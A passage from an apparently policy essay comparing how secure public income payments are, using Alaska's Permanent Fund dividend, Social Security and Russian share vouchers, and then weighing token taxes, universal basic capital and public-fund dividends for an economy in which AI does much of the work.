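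Gratitude is different from dependence, since people who vote for a government that made them better off may just be voting in their own interest. They are dependent when they think the government is bad but vote for it because they are afraid to lose the money. None of these studies separates gratitude from fear well, and none covers people whose whole income came from the state.

### Alaska's dividend

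Alaska has paid almost all its residents an equal yearly dividend since 1982. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put part of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. The constitution protects the fund's principal, so the legislature can spend only its investment earnings. The dividend comes from an ordinary law, whose formula gives residents roughly half of the fund's average earnings over the previous five years.

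For a long time the dividend's popularity protected it. In 1999, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government. The vote was only advisory, but about 83% said no, and politicians left the money alone for another 17 years.

Then oil prices collapsed again. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, which cut each payment from around $2,050 to $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the full amount. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. It held that the dividend formula could not commit the money in advance, because the state constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose. Legislators have to approve each dividend as part of the budget, and the governor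 can veto it.

The dividend formula is still law, but politicians now choose the amount (Fortune, 2025). In 2021 the governor proposed $2,350 and negotiators settled on $1,100 (Alaska Public Media, 2021). Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the lowest ever (Juneau Empire, *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee*). In April 2026 the state House voted for $1,500 (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*), but the final budget again provided $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs. KSTK (2026) reports that the extra $200 was meant to share a rise in oil revenue caused by the war between the United States and Iran.

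The fund itself has done very well. It was worth $91.9 billion in 2026 and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). A $1,000 dividend for nearly 600,000 people costs about a sixth of that $3.8 billion.

The dividend shrank because it had to compete with schools and other services for money every year, in a state with no income tax or general sales tax. Cutting it by $1,000 costs a cleaner and a surgeon the same amount, whereas an income tax would cost the surgeon far more, so richer residents had good reason to prefer the cut. Mike Dunleavy became governor in 2018 after promising full payments, but his election didn't restore them because a governor can only reduce the amount the legislature approves.

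Alaskans lost about half of their dividend while they still had jobs, votes and unions. This is a bad sign for people who would have to defend a much larger payment with only their votes. But no legislature has dared to abolish the dividend in more than forty years, and politicians can't withhold it from their opponents' supporters. The dividend is, however, far too small to let anyone refuse work.

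### Who can stop the payment

A payment that depends on the annual budget is the easiest to stop, because it ends unless a majority approves it again. Disagreement among politicians is enough to put it at risk.

A law can make payment the default. Social Security pays benefits without a new vote each year, so opponents have to pass a law to cut them. Congress can still cut them, even for a small group. In 1954 it ended benefits for people deported on certain grounds, including past membership in the Communist Party. Ephram Nestor, who had paid into the system for 19 years, lost his pension under this rule. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1960, reasoning that workers don't own their future benefits the way they own property.

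Constitutional rules are harder to change. Alaska's legislature has often been short of money, but it has never been able to spend the Permanent Fund's principal. This protection is incomplete, because inflation reduces the principal's value unless legislators add to it. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that none of that year's earnings went into the principal, for the second year in a row. Dunleavy tried to put the dividend in the constitution too, but that takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, and legislators didn't want to give up control of the money.

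People who own shares individually don't need anyone to approve a payment. A government that wanted the income back would have to tax or seize the shares, which would alarm other shareholders. But company boards can decide to pay no dividends, and owners can sell their shares. Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people sold them cheaply or put them into funds that collapsed, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry.

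| Design | Who can stop the payment | What happens if politicians disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | A legislative majority, or a governor with a veto | It may lapse |
| Law with automatic funding | A majority that passes a new law | It continues |
| Constitutional rule | Usually a larger majority, often with voters' approval, or a court that reads the rule narrowly | It continues |
| Individually owned shares | Company boards, a government that taxes or seizes shares, or owners who sell | It continues while companies pay dividends |

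All four designs still need courts and officials who obey the rules. They differ in how many people have to agree before payments stop and in how visible that decision is.

### Proposals for an AI economy

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. If the tax were 10%, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts. Each country would tax the AI used there, so countries without AI companies of their own would also get revenue.

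The proposal is mostly about how to collect money, and it leaves open who would receive it and who could stop the payments. It also exempts AI services that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. That makes sense while people are the main customers. But if companies came to spend most of their income on machines and on one another's services, the tax would cover a shrinking share of the economy, and any payments that relied on it would shrink relative to the economy too.

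Growiec and colleagues compare a wide range of policies and conclude that only those that share out capital income can keep inequality down once AI does all essential work. They favor either a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital income and rises with it, or "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a stake in the machines.

A tax on capital income and shared ownership of capital can pay people the same amount. In the economy of 100 households where capital earns 90, a 30% tax on capital income, shared equally, gives each household 0.27. Equal stakes in 30% of all capital also pay each household 0.27, if companies pay out their profits. The survey treats both policies as good answers to inequality, but they can end in very different ways. The government has to collect the tax from unwilling owners every year, while the stakes keep paying unless somebody takes them away or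 people sell them.

A public fund is somewhere in between. In *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) propose one that would own shares in companies and pay citizens a dividend, and they cite Alaska as a precedent. Companies that received major public research grants, computing power or contracts would give the fund 1–5% of their shares. The fund would also receive part of a new charge on automated production. Its returns would pay for the dividend, insurance for displaced workers, education and public services.

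Such small stakes wouldn't replace wages. Even if every company in the economy of 100 households gave up 5%, each household would receive 0.045 a year, after losing 0.5 in wages. The rest would have to come from the charge. Its rate would depend partly on how far a company's machines replaced workers instead of helping them, and companies would have a strong incentive to lobby over that judgment. The dividend would also compete with public services for the same money, as it does in Alaska.

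Larger stakes would pay people more, but they would also give the fund more influence over how companies run. A fund that owned 30% of every AI company could often decide who managed each one. If the government appointed the fund's directors, it would control people's income and much of the industry that produced it. Letting citizens elect the directors, or vote their own portion of the shares, would leave that power with the people who depend on the payments.
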